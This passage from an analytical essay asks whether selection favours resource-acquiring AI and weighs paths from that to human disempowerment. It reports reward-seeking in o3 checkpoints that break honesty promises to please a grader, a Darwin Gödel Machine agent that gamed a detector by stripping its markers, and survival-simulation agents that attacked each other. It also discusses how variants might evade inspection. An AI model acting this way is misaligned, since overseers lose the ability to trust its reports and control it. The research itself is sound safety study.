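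*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter to the same journal, proposes a way to tell when a system is getting close. Rana and Singh would check whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, whether anything alters them, what selects among the results, and what access the system has to the outside world. For selection they list rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion. These do not all favour the same behaviour, so regulators would need to know which was at work before they could say whether acquisitive systems had an advantage.

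### When acquisition stops paying

Countermeasures can outweigh the gains from acquiring resources. Suppose that taking extra resources adds 6 percentage points to a variant's growth in each period, but that each period also brings a 10 per cent chance that people detect this and remove half of the copies that existed when the period began. The expected loss is 10 per cent of 50 points, or 5 points, so acquisition brings an expected net gain of 1 point per period. If the chance of detection rises to 15 per cent, the expected loss is 7.5 points and acquisition brings an expected net loss of 1.5 points per period. The break-even chance is 12 per cent.

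| Variant | Growth added | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6 points | 10% | 5 points | +1 point |
| Bold, under stricter inspection | 6 points | 15% | 7.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Discreet | 4 points | 2% | 1 point | +3 points |

The behaviour is the same in the first two rows. The fitness of acquisition depends on the environment, and a modest improvement in inspection can make selection disfavour acquisition, the reverse of premise 3.

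The third row bears on the warning about imperfect control. A discreet variant that takes less, and that people seldom catch, does better than the bold one at either level of inspection. So inspection can favour evasion, as Müller and colleagues expect. In this example it also favours restraint, because the discreet variant avoids detection partly by taking less. Which effect is larger depends on whether it is easier to avoid detection by hiding what one takes or by taking less.

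Expected gains can mislead when detection strikes all the copies together. Suppose the variant's rivals hold steady, so that in an ordinary period its numbers grow by a factor of 1.06, and in a period with a detection they fall to 0.56 of what they were. Over 100 periods with ten detections, the bold variant's numbers change by a factor of

1.06^90 × 0.56^10 ≈ 0.57

so it ends up with 43 per cent fewer copies than it began with, despite an expected gain of 1 point in every period. The average is positive only because a few lucky runs with very few detections grow enormous. If instead the variant consists of many separate groups of copies, and people detect each group independently, good and bad luck even out within each period. The total then grows by about 1 per cent a period and reaches 2.7 times its original size. The same behaviour can therefore fail in a model that one company runs,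 and can withdraw all at once, and succeed in an open-weight model with copies on thousands of unconnected computers.

Nobody knows these numbers for AI systems. Firms could estimate some of them by comparing how quickly customers adopt agents with different spending limits, or by recording how often audits catch agents that exceed their limits. Such estimates would be much better evidence for or against premise 3 than an analogy with dogs or bacteria.

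### From outgrowing rivals to disempowering people

Even if premise 3 were secure, it would show only that acquisitive systems outgrow other AI systems. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources, meaning that no person decides how the systems use those resources. If every system had an equal share of that 1 per cent, an acquisitive variant that made up 99 per cent of AI systems would still control less than 1 per cent of the world's resources. Thorstad's "catastrophic goal pursuit" concerns power great enough to permanently disempower humanity, and a variant would not gain that much power just by taking over the AI population.

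AI systems would also have to gain resources faster than people do. The equation for two competing variants applies here too. If the resources that AI systems control grew at 10 per cent a year, and everyone else's at 3 per cent, AI systems would go from controlling 1 per cent of all resources to controlling half in about 66 years. But people can see a trend like that and respond by changing the law, withdrawing hardware or refusing to trade. An argument for disempowerment needs a reason why people would not respond in time. For example, they might have come to depend on the systems, each country might fear falling behind if it acted alone, or the growth might be too fast.

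HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research presents the last step as needing no special circumstances. AI systems and people share common resources, so a system that replicates efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. This holds if the replication continues for long enough and nothing checks it. Most populations of living things meet a check well before they use up the resources available to them. The same summary cites the rabies virus as proof that an organism can manipulate and harm a much more intelligent one. Rabies is a good example of harm, but it has infected mammals for thousands of years without coming close to displacing them.

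Boudry relies on precedents such as parasites, which rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators, which rarely eat all their prey. Computer viruses and the defences against them have also been in an arms race for decades, and neither has won permanently. He expects the same of feral AI, which obedient AI systems would hunt down, and thinks only an extremely rapid takeoff in one system's abilities could change this.

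He notes one exception, that our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals. He replies that those animals had no clever allies, whereas feral systems would have to compete with domesticated ones. This reply is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption and fails in the same circumstances, for instance if obedience slows the domesticated systems or if they turn out not to be obedient.

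Dependence on hosts helps restrain parasites, because a parasite that kills off its hosts dies with them. AI systems now depend on people to build chips, run power stations and repair data centres, so a variant that badly damaged the human economy would soon damage its own growth. That restraint would weaken as machines took over the work, which is a further limit of the parasite comparison.

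## What training and digital evolution experiments show

Researchers have measured how some behaviours spread when variants compete under a fixed criterion, both inside single models during training and in populations of programs. Nobody has measured how fast acquisitive AI systems outgrow their rivals, but these results give some idea of when starting tendencies determine the outcome and when selection overrides them.

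### Starting share and advantage in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question several times, a *grader* (usually another program) scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The variants are different ways of responding within one model. They compete because giving one kind of answer more often means giving the others less often.

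The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two influences directly. Beam's developers measured how common various behaviours were after the language model had learned to imitate example answers but before reinforcement learning. These starting shares helped predict the model's later behaviour, but reinforcement learning could change them dramatically. The developers made better predictions when they also used each behaviour's *selective advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeded that of the alternatives. They compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Those gains concern principles the developers were deliberately training for, so the comparison is weaker evidence about behaviours that no one was rewarding.

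In the developers' formula, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of the answers gains

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

in each batch of training. Here θ is the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely it is, Ā is how far above average its answers score, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The formula includes π because only answers that show the behaviour can strengthen it.

That factor makes the starting share matter much more than it did in the hallway. There, each right-goer produced three copies however rare right-goers were, so a small starting share caused only a modest delay. In training, a behaviour found in one answer in a thousand gets roughly a hundredth of the push given to an equally successful behaviour found in one answer in ten. Suppose a behaviour competes with a single alternative, keeps a constant lead in reward, and takes about 130 batches to go from 10 per cent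 of answers to half. The formula then implies much longer waits from lower starting shares than the replicator equation does.

| Starting share | Batches to reach half, replicator equation | Batches to reach half, training formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 130 |
| 1% | 280 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 420 | 10,000 |

A run of 1,000 batches would make the first behaviour dominant and leave the third almost where it started. The real difference may be smaller, because Beam's training method divides scores by how much they vary within each group of answers. This gives extra reinforcement to a rare behaviour when it is the only one to succeed on a hard question. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's starting point shapes its training, also describes "rich-get-richer dynamics".

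Selection cannot favour a behaviour that never appears. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that would have correlated with high reward could not spread if no available answer showed it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that what a model tries during training determines which motives the reward ever evaluates.

Soubki and colleagues also tested the Price equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they checked how much more often the model chose a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Over 100 updates, the equation's selection term closely matched the measured change. But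 they calculated that term at each step from the model's probabilities before and after the update, so it accounts for changes that have already happened. Beam's developers attempted the harder task of predicting changes from the starting point.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers verified it on several models and training set-ups. The blog post *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because that strategy can work across many environments.

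To see why this could happen, suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practiced 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practiced just 100 times. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and providing it, can still improve with all 10,000 attempts, as long as what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

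The toy model in *Physics of RL* divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how it will be graded (reward-seeking) and those where it relies on skills specific to the task (local skills). In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out because it starts out more successful and local skills improve too slowly to catch up, or because it improves faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it transfers between them at least as well as local skills do.

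In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still take over if there were enough environments. The boundary was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor. The choice of training environments can therefore override a starting tendency, at least in the model. But the simulations involved no language model, and they assumed that getting better at a task does nothing to improve reward-seeking at that task. One commenter objected that reward-seeking should also have a drawback, because if it only works by drawing on task-specific skill, it might be more effective for training to develop that skill further.

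According to the post, the same mathematics could apply to seeking power as a means to other ends, if doing so helped in enough environments. The same would be true of gathering resources. If agents did better in most of their training environments by obtaining extra computing power, varied training should strengthen that habit. But if most environments gave agents a fixed budget, or penalised them for exceeding it, training would not favour the habit.

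### Siding with the grader

A model that pursues high scores and a model that pursues its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about their graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing tasks. The more the copies' behavior differed in the direction of what their graders supposedly rewarded, the more reward-seeking the researchers judged the model to be.

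The researchers applied this test to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that developed its capabilities without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
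|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations where authorities disagreed about harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. A greater willingness to believe whatever they read therefore does not by itself explain the trend.

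The strength of the trend varied across evaluations, and all the o3 checkpoints came from a single run. The model's other abilities may have changed during the run, including its ability to reason about graders. The early checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the comparison how common reward-seeking was at the start.

Evidence that training can make a model lean towards the grader's preferences is stronger for another model, gpt-oss-120b. Its average shift towards those preferences was already 33 percentage points, and it rose to 86 after researchers trained the model by rewarding it for cheating on tests.

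A small replication, done for a course project, did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 differs from the model in the original study in both its starting point and its training, so the result doesn't show which difference matters. But it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more reward-seeking.

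None of this measures resource acquisition. A model can break a promise to get a better score without trying to acquire more computing power. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the process that scores it, and extra computing power might help it do that. But their experiments test whose preferences a model follows, and a model could follow the grader's every time while using no more resources than its task requires.

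### When different motives earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris consider several predictions about the motives training produces. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, have a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal that it serves by performing well. All three could produce behaviour that earns high reward, so selection on behaviour alone can't determine which one results. Their model therefore also includes implicit priors, meaning that training may produce some motives more readily than others even when they earn equal reward.

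A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the original model left out how an AI system might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that do as well as possible in training. It also mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable there. This can help a model with good motives earn nearly as much reward as a reward-seeker, which reduces the bad motive's advantage. Changing the examples a model imitates beforehand would instead alter the bad motive's starting share.

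An experiment without a fixed criterion had much less predictable results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on the scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, without telling it what deserved a high score. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the request for a score had one wording in half the runs and another in the other half. The resulting models all differed. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a party loyalist, and one praised its own answers as worth full marks.

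Runs that started with the same tendencies didn't all end the same way, even when they used the same wording. Small random differences could change how a model scored itself, and those scores then shaped its next answers. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and the model was very small, but the results suggest that predictions like Beam's depend on the criterion staying the same throughout.

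### Parasites that nobody selected

In these training experiments, selection acted on responses within a model. In Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray created and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), selection acted on whole programs that copied themselves. Tierra began with a single 80-instruction program. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random mutations changed their code. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Ray gave the programs no task and didn't score them.

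Parasites soon appeared. One was only 45 instructions long because it lacked the code for copying itself and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. It had less to copy, so it reproduced faster, but it couldn't reproduce without hosts. Hosts that resisted it then evolved. Hyper-parasites appeared later and used parasites' processor time to copy their own code.

There were no parasites at the start, so starting tendencies did not decide this outcome. Parasites arose by mutation and spread by selection. The first ones exploited their hosts but also needed less memory and time per copy. The hyper-parasites gained processor time at others' expense. They are the clearest case in these experiments of selection producing resource acquisition without goals or planning.

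But Ray's design helped determine which programs succeeded. These parasites could exist only because Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code. Ray could also change how processor time depended on a program's length, which determined whether selection favoured short programs or long ones. And unlike a commercial AI system, a program in Tierra did not depend on people deciding to keep running it.

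### Coding agents bred on benchmarks

People have much more control in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025. It starts with one coding agent that can rewrite its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives those that still work. It then chooses the next parents from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few existing offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from about 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

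Selection clearly produced better agents than the starting one, but only within limits the researchers had set. The agents inherited better tools and ways of working, but the underlying language model never changed and kept whatever tendencies it had. The agents improved much less when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, partly because some of the best agents descended from versions with unimpressive scores.

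*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) provides a useful model for thinking about such tests. In the model, people or automated systems keep some instances of an agent and drop others, according to how often each action earns a reward. When people judge the results, the reward for finishing a task can depend on the situation. In a *sandbox*, an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished, so finishing always earns a reward. Selection there favours agents that finish even when people would have wanted them to stop.

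A related failure occurred in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the researchers tried to reduce the agents' false claims that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, without fixing the false claims. Selection rewarded this workaround even though people had chosen the criterion. The agents had no comparable way to benefit from acquiring resources, because the researchers ran them in isolated environments with time limits and decided which ones to copy.

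### Populations with resources at stake

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes selected agents by the resources they held. In each generation, twelve agents took turns giving resources to one another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The half with the most resources at the end survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. After ten generations, populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become far more cooperative, and held much more resources on average, than those running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

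The criterion was the same for every population, so it could not explain the difference between them. The underlying models' tendencies mattered a great deal, and populations running on the same model also varied between runs. Selection for resources didn't reliably produce grasping agents, even though an agent that gave nothing away kept more in any single exchange. This is evidence against a simple version of premise 3, in which agents that take more from others always end up with more.

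In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive and could gather it, share it, reproduce or attack each other. When energy was extremely scarce, attack rates exceeded 80 per cent in the strongest models. When agents were told to fetch treasure from across a deadly area, the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so the attacks mostly reflect tendencies the model already had. Measuring selection would require agents with different inherited tendencies and a record of which left more descendants.

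Ten generations would also be too few to detect most advantages. If an acquisitive variant began at 10 per cent of a population and left 5 per cent more copies than its rivals each generation, it would reach only about 15 per cent after ten. In a population of twelve agents, this increase is less than one agent, which chance could easily hide. Tierra ran for far more generations, but its programs were a few dozen instructions long and had no customers or regulators who could respond to them.
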